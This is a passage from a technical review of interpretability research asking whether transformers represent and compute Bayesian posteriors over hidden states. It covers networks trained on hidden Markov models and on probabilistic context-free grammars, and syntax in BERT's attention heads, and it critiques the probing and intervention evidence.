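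These controls do not rule out the possibility that the belief state can be recovered from the network only because the correct prediction determines it. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the probability that the next token is 0 equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of state 0, so one can calculate the belief state from the correct prediction. The same is true of the values that Shai and colleagues used. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore contain this information just before its output, whether or not it uses belief states to make its predictions.

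Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. They measured the distances between belief states in the network's representation. Distances between the exact belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network therefore kept information that was not needed to predict the next token but might help predict later ones. This information was spread across layers, and the regression worked only when it used the activations of all layers together.

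The RRXOR result is good evidence that the network encodes belief states. Shai and colleagues mention later work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, so the result is not evidence about attention in particular. They also say that they did not test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating.

### Accurate probes can mislead

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained and tested whether the directions found by regression affect its output. Ordinary regression can give a lot of weight to directions that the network hardly uses. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along one of their principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation), $c$ is their covariance with the belief and $n$ is the number of data points, the regression weight for that direction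 is

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Ordinary regression sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a tiny covariance can produce a huge weight if the variance is even smaller. Ridge regression avoids this by using a positive $\lambda$, which penalises large weights.

Ordinary regression decoded the belief states with an average squared error of 0.00009, but it relied on directions along which the activations barely varied, with a variance of about $10^{-8}$. When Emneby and colleagues shifted the activations along these directions to represent a different belief, the output hardly changed. Ridge regression was less accurate, with an error of 0.004, but shifting the activations along its directions gave nearly the output that the new belief implied. The output's average squared error was 0.002 with ridge regression and 0.21 with ordinary regression.

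So the network had directions that both encoded the belief and affected the output, but the most accurate probe did not find them. Ridge regression succeeded partly because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that made these interventions work best. They also intervened at the final layer norm, after which the network only has to convert its activations into token probabilities. For Mess3, changing the belief at that point amounts to changing the prediction, so the experiment does not show how the network arrived at the belief.

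A posterior can even be decodable from an untrained transformer. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states. Linear probes explained 78% to 93% of the variation in the exact beliefs, depending on how much the tokens revealed about the states. But probes on an untrained transformer of the same design did almost as well. Their average KL divergence from the exact beliefs was 0.032 in the easiest condition, against 0.029 after training, and practically the same as after training in the other two conditions. A probe that saw only the last four tokens beat both. The beliefs in these processes evidently depend mostly on recent tokens, and a transformer with random weights still carries information about those tokens. The training control of Shai and colleagues suggests that the finer details of the Mess3 fractal cannot be decoded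 without training.

The belief states in a Mess3 network may also never become exact. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the process ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and both the prediction error and the decoding error kept falling. In one network trained a hundred times as long, the decoding error eventually rose again and then began to level off. The decoding error measures the distance from the exact posterior, so it should not rise if the network is converging on that posterior. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior and suggests that the network was converging on something nearby that it could express.

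### What attention computes

Bayesian updating is recursive, which makes it difficult for a transformer. The belief after the tenth token depends on the belief after the ninth, but an attention layer processes all positions at once, before it has computed a belief for any of them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how trained transformers handle this problem. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3 with many values of $\alpha$ and $x$, and examined the residual stream before and after the feed-forward layer.

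After the feed-forward layer, they found a close match to the fractal of exact belief states. Between attention and the feed-forward layer, they found a different fractal. A simple formula predicted its shape:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $r_d$ is the approximate belief after $d$ tokens, $\pi$ is the stationary distribution, $S_d$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each term in the sum is the correction that one token would justify if it were the only token observed. The formula adds these corrections as if each token provided separate information.

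An older token says less about the current state, because the process may have moved since then. In Mess3, every step multiplies the correction by $1-3x$, which is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. If $n$ counts the steps back from the current position, the formula becomes

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} (1-3x)^n \big[\Pr(S \mid z_{d-n}) - \pi\big]$$

where $\Pr(S \mid z)$ is the belief after a single token, which for token 0 is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) if $\alpha = 0.6$.

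This is almost an attention layer, because the power of $1-3x$ can serve as the attention weight and the correction in brackets as the value. In the transformer for $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell to about 0.55 of their previous value with each additional step. After multiplication by the output matrix, the value vectors formed three clusters that pointed towards the three corners of the triangle.

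Attention weights must add up to one, but the powers of 0.55 do not. For three tokens they are 1, 0.55 and 0.3025, which add up to 1.8525. The network can make up for this with the lengths of its value vectors and with the current token's own embedding, which is already in the residual stream. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what these lengths and embeddings would have to be. For example, the second position gave unusually high weight to the first, so the first value vector had to be shorter than the others, and it was. The only clear failure was that the embeddings at the first two positions pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the researchers do not know why.

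The formula also explains why the intermediate pattern is a fractal. With each new token, the deviation from $\pi$ shrinks to $1-3x$ times its previous size, and then one of three fixed corrections is added, so the pattern consists of smaller copies of itself with the same shape. Bayesian updating also divides by the probability of the new token, which depends on the previous belief, and this division distorts the copies.

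### The additive approximation in numbers

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, token 0 raises the probability of state 0 by $0.6 - 1/3$, or about 0.267. After three 0s, the additive formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.267 \times (1 + 0.55 + 0.3025) \approx 0.827$$

The exact probability is 0.788. The table compares the two as the run of 0s gets longer.

| Tokens so far | Exact probability of state 0 | Additive approximation |
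|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The additive formula becomes overconfident because every 0 at a given distance shifts the belief by the same amount. In exact updating, a 0 changes the belief less when state 0 was already probable. The two methods also give different results when the evidence is mixed. After a 0 followed by a 1, the exact belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) and the additive one is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which gives too little probability to state 2.

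These differences would be hard to detect from the network's predictions. After a long run of 0s, the exact belief gives the next 0 a probability of 0.440, and the additive belief gives it 0.464. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats, so someone comparing outputs could easily mistake a network that computed only the additive belief for one that computed the exact posterior.

The paper's appendix contains two versions of the formula, which it presents as equivalent for Mess3, so anyone who repeats the calculation may get different numbers. One version uses (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), as above. The other normalises each row of the matrix for token 0, which gives the probability of the new state for each possible previous state, and then averages the rows equally. This leaves out the information the token gives about the previous state. The results are 0.522 after one 0, 0.684 after three and 0.754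 after a long run, all below the exact values. In Mess3, the two versions produce the same shape at different sizes, so the mistake does not undermine the match between the predicted and observed fractals.

The match was close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. For $x = 0.15$, the additive formula is guaranteed to give valid probabilities only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.18 and 0.63. The two ranges may be similar by coincidence, since nothing forces activations to stay inside the triangle. But with the values Shai and colleagues used, the formula would give state 0 a "probability" of 3.1 after ten 0s in a row, so later layers would have far more to correct.

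### The second attention head and the feed-forward layer

If $x$ is greater than 1/3, $1-3x$ is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. For example, when $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in state 0 one step ago is evidence against state 0 now. The successive multipliers are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, but attention weights cannot be negative.

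Piotrowski and colleagues therefore expected these processes to require two attention heads. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. In transformers with two, the heads had value vectors pointing in opposite directions and together produced the alternating pattern. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a single network, because the theory correctly predicted which processes would need an extra component.

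The feed-forward layer then turns the additive belief into a close approximation of the exact one by stretching some parts of the intermediate fractal and compressing others. It works on each position separately, so it cannot add more evidence from other tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this step, so they explain attention much more completely than the feed-forward layer.

In these networks, attention does a well-defined part of the inference by discounting each token's evidence for its age and summing the results. Its weights are not the posterior over hidden states, since they are practically the same for the tokens 0, 0, 0 as for 0, 1, 2, although the correct beliefs differ greatly. On Singh and Buckley's interpretation, the weights would still be an exact posterior over connections between positions, but Mess3 contains no such connections. The posterior over hidden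 states appears only after the feed-forward layer.

This comes closer to showing the implementation than a probe does, because Piotrowski and colleagues measured the weights and values that the layer uses to compute its output. However, they did not alter these quantities to test whether the rest of the network responded as predicted. Their results also cover only one layer and one convenient family of processes, in which every correction fades at the same rate. They note that the match no longer holds in detail when the first layer has many attention heads.

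Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a similar computation in a one-layer transformer they trained on a single three-state HMM. Attention collected the most recent tokens, and the network's output was close to that of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. As in the additive formula, each token's contribution depended only on what the token was and how far back it was. But these contributions were added before the final softmax, so they affected the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of the beliefs.

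### Several hidden processes at once

Text has many hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 processes with two of another kind, so that each of 432 tokens stood for one combination of the five processes' outputs. Representing a joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs takes ten. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

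Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes are independent. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other in ways that separate beliefs could not capture, transformers still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually. Early in training, these networks therefore represented the latent variables as independent, as a mean-field distribution does. The similarity is in what the networks stored, which they could have computed by a method quite unlike mean-field updates.

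### Belief states in language models

A language model that reads the output of an unfamiliar HMM has to infer the HMM's probabilities as well as its current state. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, 20,000-token sequences from 40 HMMs, chosen because such models could learn to predict them well. Towards the end of the sequences, linear probes at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the exact belief states.

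For Mess3, one of the four families of HMMs, the probes could not distinguish beliefs from next-token predictions. For two of the other families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the correct next-token probabilities did. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with ones that represented the beliefs from another sequence. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new beliefs implied, while random beliefs had no such effect. They constructed the replacements with a regression that predicts activations from beliefs, which avoids the problem that Emneby and colleagues found. But Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the whole effect could come from the part of the belief that determines the next token.

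They interpret their results as evidence that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction, though the approximation was fairly rough. In each family, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who knew the HMM and applied Bayes' rule to only the last three to five tokens.

Dai and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that language models use approximations based on a limited number of recent tokens instead of optimal step-by-step updating. In the early layers of Qwen-3-1.7B, they could decode the exact belief for an HMM with noisy tokens and slowly changing states. But when they replaced the entire activation at one position with that from another sequence, the prediction did not change to match, possibly because later layers attended to the earlier tokens again. In OLMo-2-1B, a smaller model that predicted the HMMs less well, they could also decode the beliefs,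 but such replacements failed completely.

Their evidence for the limited window is less clear. Among the approximate methods they compared, the one based on recent tokens had the strongest effect on Qwen's predictions. But they represented it by its next-token scores, which are bound to be closely connected with the output. Replacing the exact beliefs also worked in later layers. These experiments do not rule out that the model tracks belief states, which it could do imperfectly using only recent evidence.

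Sequences of a few repeated letters are still very different from text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a language model to write ordinary-looking documents while a hidden variable with eight values slightly altered the model's activations. The variable could move only between neighbouring values on a ring. Jerpelea knew how each value changed the probability of every word, and so could calculate the exact posterior over the variable. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

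A probe on this transformer explained 49% of the variation in the posterior. On the same test documents, a probe on a control network explained 41%. The control's training documents had the same eight values but allowed jumps between any two of them, so it could learn to recognise the values but not which ones were neighbours. The gap of eight percentage points is therefore better evidence of belief updating than the 49% is. The gap disappeared when Jerpelea tested only text from before the variable's first change, where knowing the neighbours would not help.

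Researchers have also looked for belief states about variables they did not plant. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which is limited to numerical tasks, reports that language models represent some posteriors on curved surfaces, which a linear probe would capture only approximately. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B's activations on ordinary text for triangles and similar shapes with more corners, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature used to build the shape, which was not true of three randomly assembled shapes.

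One of the five seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for the first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner scored 0.42 for producing the intended kind of text, but one of the random shapes scored 0.36. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary. Nobody knows the exact posterior over grammatical person in ordinary text, so there was no way to check whether positions inside the triangle matched the right probabilities.

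## Models trained on artificial grammars

The latent structure of a sentence is usually a tree of phrases inside larger phrases, which is more complex than the single state of a hidden Markov model. Researchers write a grammar, generate text from it and train a transformer on that text, so that they can know the exact posterior over trees. Several groups have concluded that the trained networks approximate the inside-outside algorithm, the standard exact method for these grammars. They have good evidence that the networks represent the phrases of the hidden tree, but much weaker evidence that the networks compute a posterior over trees.

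### The inside-outside algorithm

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) is a list of rules, each with a probability, for rewriting symbols called *nonterminals*, which typically stand for types of phrase. Generation starts from a root symbol and applies rules until only words remain. "Context-free" means that a symbol's neighbours don't affect which rules apply to it.

The following small grammar generates commands. VP stands for verb phrase, NP for noun phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. The root is VP.

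| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| VP → V NP | 0.7 |
| VP → VP PP | 0.3 |
| NP → "men" | 0.5 |
| NP → "binoculars" | 0.3 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.2 |
| PP → P NP | 1 |
| V → "watch" | 1 |
| P → "with" | 1 |

"Watch men with binoculars" has two trees under this grammar. If the binoculars are for watching, "watch men" is a phrase, and the product of the rule probabilities is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0315. If the men have the binoculars, "men with binoculars" is a phrase, and the product is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0525, gives posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

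Listing every tree soon becomes impossible, because a 25-word sentence has more than a trillion binary tree shapes. The inside-outside algorithm, which Baker published in 1979, avoids this by calculating two numbers for every symbol $A$ and every stretch of words from $i$ to $j$. The *inside probability* $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that $A$ generates exactly those words. The algorithm starts with single words and works up to longer stretches, adding up all the ways to split each stretch in two:

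$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The *outside probability* $\beta(A,i,j)$ is the probability of generating all the other words with $A$ filling the gap from $i$ to $j$. It is 1 for the root over the whole sentence, and the algorithm passes it down from each phrase to its parts. A part can be the right or the left half of a larger phrase $B$, so there are two sums:

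$$\beta(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\Big[\sum_{k<i} P(B \to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j) + \sum_{k>j} P(B \to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)\Big]$$

The product of the two numbers, divided by the probability of the whole sentence, is the posterior probability that the stretch is a phrase of type $A$.

| Words | Symbol | Inside | Outside | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watch men | VP | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
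| men with binoculars | NP | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| with binoculars | PP | 0.3 | 0.175 | 1 |
| watch men with binoculars | VP | 0.0525 | 1 | 1 |

The same calculation gives the best possible prediction for a hidden word. The outside probability of a symbol at position $i$ does not depend on the word there, so it can be computed with that word hidden. Multiplying by the probability that the symbol produces a word $w$, and adding up over symbols, gives

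$$P(w_i = w \mid \text{other words}) \propto \sum_A \beta(A,i,i)\,P(A \to w)$$

The posterior predictive minimises cross-entropy. If the last word of "watch men with binoculars" is hidden, that position must be an NP, so the prediction is 0.625 for "men" and 0.375 for "binoculars". Both trees give this prediction, so a program that considered only the first tree would predict the word just as well.

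### A transformer built to run the algorithm

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm exactly. Its constructions need $2L-1$ layers for sentences of up to $L$ words. The first half of the network computes inside probabilities for longer and longer stretches of the sentence, and the second half computes outside probabilities for shorter and shorter ones. The version with hard attention, where each position attends to only one other, needs $4|N|$ attention heads per layer for a grammar with $|N|$ nonterminals. A version with soft attention and relative positions needs $|N|$ heads per layer.

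In the hard-attention version, each position stores the inside probabilities of all stretches that start or end there. At "watch", these include 1 for V over "watch" and 0.35 for VP over "watch men". At "binoculars", they include 0.03 for NP over "men with binoculars" and 0.3 for PP over "with binoculars". An attention head for VP multiplies the matching pairs, weights them by the rule probabilities and adds them up:

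$$0.7 \times 1 \times 0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.35 \times 0.3 = 0.0525$$

In these constructions, the attention score between the first and last words equals the inside probability of the whole sentence. The constructions replace softmax with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. With softmax, the score would no longer equal that probability. So the constructions show that something close to a transformer, but without softmax, can run the algorithm.

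The networks that Zhao and colleagues designed are much larger than real ones. For a grammar of English with 1,600 nonterminals and 25-word sentences, they calculated that the soft-attention version would need about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors of length 80,000. BERT has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of length 768. Keeping only the most frequent nonterminals and compressing their probabilities reduced the number of attention heads per layer to 15, but the network would still need 51 layers, and the F1 score for parsing real sentences fell from 78.8 to 71.3.

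Other constructions are much shallower. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes one that runs the same layers repeatedly and uses padding tokens as extra workspace. The number of steps it needs to decide whether a grammar generates a sentence grows only with the logarithm of the sentence's length. All these results show only that suitable weights exist. Training might find other weights that predict equally well by a different method.

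### Span probabilities in trained networks

Zhao and colleagues trained networks like BERT to fill in masked words in sentences generated from their English PCFG. These sentences follow English syntax but have no coherent meaning, so a probe cannot use meaning to guess the structure.

Probes recovered much of the tree. A small neural network reached an F1 score of 73.7 from the activations of the 12-layer model, but below 41 from the input embeddings. The inside-outside algorithm, which was given the grammar, reached 81.6. A linear probe on the sixth layer predicted a measure of tree structure with 80% accuracy, compared with 61% on a control task in which every word had an arbitrary label. On the input embeddings, accuracy was 61% for the structure and 76% for the arbitrary labels, so the later layers had evidently added information about the tree.

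Another probe was trained to predict the posterior itself. For each stretch of words, the target was the probability of its most probable label, divided by the largest such value in the sentence. The largest value belongs to the whole sentence, which is certain to be a phrase, so this division gives the true posterior under the grammar. The probe's estimates correlated with the posterior at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word stretches. With a linear probe, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.51.

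This is evidence of encoding, though the encoding is only approximate for longer phrases. The results don't support the claim that the networks use the $2L-1$-layer procedure, because a three-layer network did almost as well as the twelve-layer one. The three-layer network had a correlation of 0.75 for ten-word stretches, an F1 score of 72.6 and about the same perplexity. Even a one-layer network reached a correlation of 0.68. The procedure would need 49 layers for a 25-word sentence, so the trained networks must have obtained this information in another way.

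Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on masked words may encourage networks to approximate the inside-outside algorithm, because that algorithm minimises the training loss. However, the trained networks may have been far from that minimum. The exact algorithm had a perplexity of 50.8 with one word hidden per sentence, while the 12-layer network had 106.7. The comparison is fair only if the network was also tested with one word hidden at a time.

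### Attention between the ends of phrases

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) chose grammars much harder to parse than English. In the hardest, cfg3f, each of the six levels below the root has only three symbols, and most strings are 200 to 350 tokens long. Almost any short stretch could belong to several kinds of phrase, so a parser has to consider the whole string. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer transformers the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next token.

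Checking whether a grammar generates a string is usually done by *dynamic programming*, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and combines them. Each subproblem is to determine whether a given symbol can generate a given stretch of the string. This is the inside calculation with yes-or-no answers in place of probabilities. If a network stores each answer at the last token of its stretch, then to combine two neighbouring phrases it must attend from the last token of the second to the last token of the first.

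Attention in the trained networks depended mostly on the distance between tokens, but after Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average for each distance, tokens at the ends of phrases still attended more to the nearest ends of other phrases. Linear probes could also identify the phrases that contained each token, and at the end of a phrase they needed only the activations at that position or right next to it. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. They add that identifying the exact version is nearly impossible, because the same calculation can run in exponentially many orders.

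The paper's own comparison models weaken the argument from attention. In one, attention depended only on distance. In another, it was fixed before training, so that each attention head averaged over the latest 1, 3, 7 or more tokens, up to 255. Neither model could direct attention to the ends of phrases. The table shows how accurately probes identified the phrase around each token in cfg3f, at the level just below the root and at a level in the middle of the tree.

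| Network | KL divergence from the true next-token distribution | Probe accuracy, middle level | Probe accuracy, just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 94.3% | 85.9% |
| Relative attention (content and distance) | 0.00043 | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Distance only | 0.00093 | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Fixed averages | 0.00112 | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | not given | 44.6% | 68.6% |

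The network with fixed averages predicted better than standard GPT-2 and encoded the phrases at least as well. Attention between phrase ends is therefore not necessary for either. A network without it might still select information through its value vectors, for example by making them small except at phrase ends. Relative attention gave the best predictions, so attention that responds to content helps, but the difference was small. As in the Mess3 networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, a network can combine evidence well using weights that don't respond to that evidence.

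Another limitation is that the probes predicted which symbol had generated each phrase, not the probability of each possible symbol. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that matching the true distribution requires a probabilistic version of dynamic programming, but they set this "subtlety" aside because the pattern of attention would be similar. Their results would therefore look the same if the network represented only a single parse.

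They also trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to fill in masked tokens from the same grammars. On cfg3f, probe accuracy just below the root was only 77.5%. They suggest that the twenty or so tokens around a masked token usually determine it, so predicting it rarely requires the larger phrases. If so, a network can come close to the Bayesian prediction for masked tokens while doing only the lower part of the inside-outside calculation.

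### Trees of a fixed shape

If every sentence has the same tree shape, a network only has to infer the symbols at the nodes, and inside-outside reduces to belief propagation on a known tree. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with binary trees four levels deep. Each sequence had 16 tokens from a vocabulary of four symbols, and each pair of symbols had only one possible parent. The complete sequence therefore determined every symbol in the tree, and when one token was hidden, only that token and its ancestors were uncertain.

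A transformer with four layers and one attention head per layer learned to predict hidden tokens with probabilities close to the exact ones. To see which correlations it used, Garnier-Brun and colleagues made "filtered" data in which the symbols at a chosen level of the tree were independent given the root. This removed the correlations between distant tokens but kept the shorter-range ones. Belief propagation designed for the full trees is no longer optimal on such data, but the transformer trained on full trees still matched its accuracy.

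This is better evidence than a match on ordinary test data, because the network made the same mistakes as a correct calculation using the wrong grammar. It had therefore learned the probabilities of the full grammar well enough to apply them to very unusual sequences. But every sequence of 16 tokens is possible under that grammar, though most are improbable, so the result shows how widely the network's answers agree with belief propagation, but not how the network computes them.

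During training, the network's predictions first resembled those of a calculation limited to short-range correlations, and then those of calculations that included progressively higher levels of the tree. Attention followed a similar order across the layers, going mostly to neighbouring tokens in the first layer and to larger blocks that matched the branches of the tree in later layers. Probes on each layer could identify a token's ancestors up to about the corresponding level but were less accurate above it.

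Belief propagation normally goes up the tree and back down, which would take eight steps here. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer that does both passes in four layers by storing extra intermediate results. Its attention depends only on position and excludes each message's own source, which avoids the double counting in Coppola's construction. The feed-forward layers do the multiplication and addition, so the attention weights again are not beliefs. The construction fits the observed attention patterns, but they say it is not an exact explanation of the trained network. On the related task of predicting the root, networks with fewer than four layers could also reach the best possible accuracy, so the number of layers does not have to match the number of levels in the tree.

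*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar order in transformers that predict the next token. Probes indicated that early layers collect local patterns and later layers combine them into a compact summary. Zhou, Wang and Yang also constructed a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of sequence length, and found that trained networks closely resembled it in predictions and internal representations. According to Parley's summary, the experiments used trees of a fixed shape, so the networks did not have to work out where phrases begin and end.

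### Trees of varying shape

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) adds uncertainty about where phrases begin and end. Its grammars come from *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026). Every tree has three levels of rules, and each node has two or three children with equal probability, which gives 1,872 possible tree shapes and sentences of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight symbols, and each symbol has two rules with two children and 16 rules with three. A quarter of all possible pairs and a quarter of all possible triples are therefore grammatical, so a stretch that looks like a phrase often isn't one.

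Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers with 6 or 12 layers to predict the last token of a sentence. The test sentences all had the largest tree, in which every node has three children. The network would have seen roughly 33,000 sentences of this shape, since training ran for more than two million steps with 128 new sentences each, and about one in 8,000 had the shape. Parley describes the shape as practically unseen because of that low frequency. Memorisation is ruled out, since there are more than $10^{16}$ sentences of this shape.

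The test loss fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. On the first plateau, the network used only the last two visible tokens. If these are $a$ and $b$, the missing token $c$ might complete a triple $abc$ or a pair $bc$, and the network could not tell which. With $v$ symbols per level and a fraction $f$ of combinations grammatical, Parley calculated the loss as

$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2$$

For $v = 8$ and $f = 1/4$, this is 1.21 nats. The network reached the next plateau when it could recognise the phrase just before the last one. Two complete triples in a row make it very likely that the last phrase is also a triple, which removes the second term and leaves $\ln(vf)$, or 0.69. Both formulas assume that $vf$ is large, but here it is only 2. Parley found the first formula accurate enough when sampling grammars, but the second is rougher, since the average it approximates is about 0.91.

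The later plateaus correspond to the inside-outside algorithm with limited knowledge of the grammar. To calculate their losses, Parley ran the algorithm with the true rules for the lowest levels of the tree and averages over all possible rules for the levels above. The algorithm gave the loss on the third plateau when it used the true rules for two levels, and the final, optimal loss when it used them for all three.

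Parley then trained linear probes on checkpoints from the four stages. Each probe predicted one hidden symbol from the activations at the last token of that symbol's phrase.

| Stage | Information that explains the loss | Hidden symbol that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The last two visible tokens | None of the three tested |
| 1b | The last phrase is a triple | Parent of tokens 22–24 |
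| 2 | Two levels of rules | Parent of tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | All three levels of rules | Ancestor of tokens 1–9 |

The earlier checkpoints serve as a control, because if the probes could compute the symbols from the raw tokens alone, they should have succeeded before the network reached the relevant stage. The match between the network's loss and the symbols the probes could recover is therefore good evidence that the network learned the grammar one level at a time and used the hidden symbols, or something closely related, to improve its predictions.

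In the fully trained 6- and 12-layer networks, probes could read the most abstract of the three symbols from the middle layer onwards. A separate probe for the missing token kept improving throughout the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second as the outside pass. Networks trained only on the largest tree had no such division. When these networks had three layers, each layer added one stage of the prediction, whereas three-layer networks trained on varying trees never reached the optimal loss, even after about ten million steps. Having to find the tree shape changed how the computation was divided among the layers.

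The evidence is less direct for an outside pass than for an inside pass. The algorithm's outside probabilities include a distribution over each ancestor of the missing token, and these distributions narrow from one level to the next. Parley probed only for the token itself, not for these distributions. The token appears gradually, as one would expect in almost any network that finishes its prediction in its later layers.

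### Other algorithms that fit the evidence

Setting $f = 1/4$ in Parley's grammar also makes probabilities nearly unnecessary. Short stretches are ambiguous, but a whole sentence almost always has only one possible tree shape. Each grammatical pair or triple has only one parent, and all rules with the same number of children are equally probable. In the test sentences, every token that completes a grammatical sentence of the right shape is therefore equally probable. A program could match inside-outside exactly by finding these tokens with yes-or-no checks of which symbols are possible and giving each token the same probability. Parley notes that a simple change to the operations in the inside pass turns it into a recognition algorithm of this kind.

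Such a program would probably pass the probe tests as well. It would have to identify the same phrases, and it would identify small ones before large ones because the large ones are made of them. A parser that committed to one tree and corrected it as needed could produce the same order. The hidden symbols are close to what statisticians call a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. Any accurate method needs this information in some form, so finding it in a model does not show which method the model uses.

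A better test would use sentences that remain ambiguous even to someone who knows the grammar. For "watch men with binoculars", the inside-outside algorithm gives the phrase "men with binoculars" a probability of 0.4, while a parser that keeps only the best tree gives it 0. Zhao and colleagues tested for such graded probabilities, but the correlation fell as phrases got longer, and they did not check whether the network used the probabilities. Garnier-Brun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers trained to output the most probable tree may struggle to match the optimal algorithm when ambiguity is high, which is when an exact posterior matters most.

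Zhao and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li, Garnier-Brun and colleagues, and Parley base their proposed mechanisms on probes, attention patterns and comparisons of predictions. Zhou and colleagues also describe their internal evidence as probing. Allen-Zhu and Li came closest to an intervention with their fixed-attention networks, but they changed the architecture before training rather than a belief inside a trained network. So the results support an output match and some degree of encoding, but not implementation.

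A proof that one of these networks runs inside-outside would not confirm the interpretation of attention that Wu and Tu derived. Their latent variable is the dependency head of each word, while the trees in these grammars are *constituency trees*, which group words into phrases without naming a head word. Each word has one dependency head, so the probabilities of its possible heads add up to one, as attention weights do. But the probabilities of phrases that start at the same word can add up to more than one. Among the phrases that start at "watch", the two-word phrase has a posterior probability of 0.6 and the whole sentence has a probability of 1, so no row of attention weights could equal these numbers.

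## Syntax in models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have no exact posterior for ordinary text, so they have compared networks with parses that linguists made by hand. This work shows that language models learn a good deal of syntax from text alone. It offers much less evidence that their attention weights are probabilities of dependency heads, as they are by construction in Wu and Tu's model.

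### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined the 144 attention heads of BERT-base. For each word, they found the other word that received the most attention and checked whether it was the correct dependency head. They also tested the opposite direction, from dependency heads to their dependents. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran much the same test on a larger BERT but ignored the direction of each link. Both groups used a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. The table gives the accuracy of the best attention head for each relation.

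| Relation | Clark and colleagues | Baseline | Htut and colleagues | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the man") | 94.3% | 51.7% | 96.3% | 56.7% |
| Object ("watched the man") | 86.8% | 40.0% | 86.4% | 40.5% |
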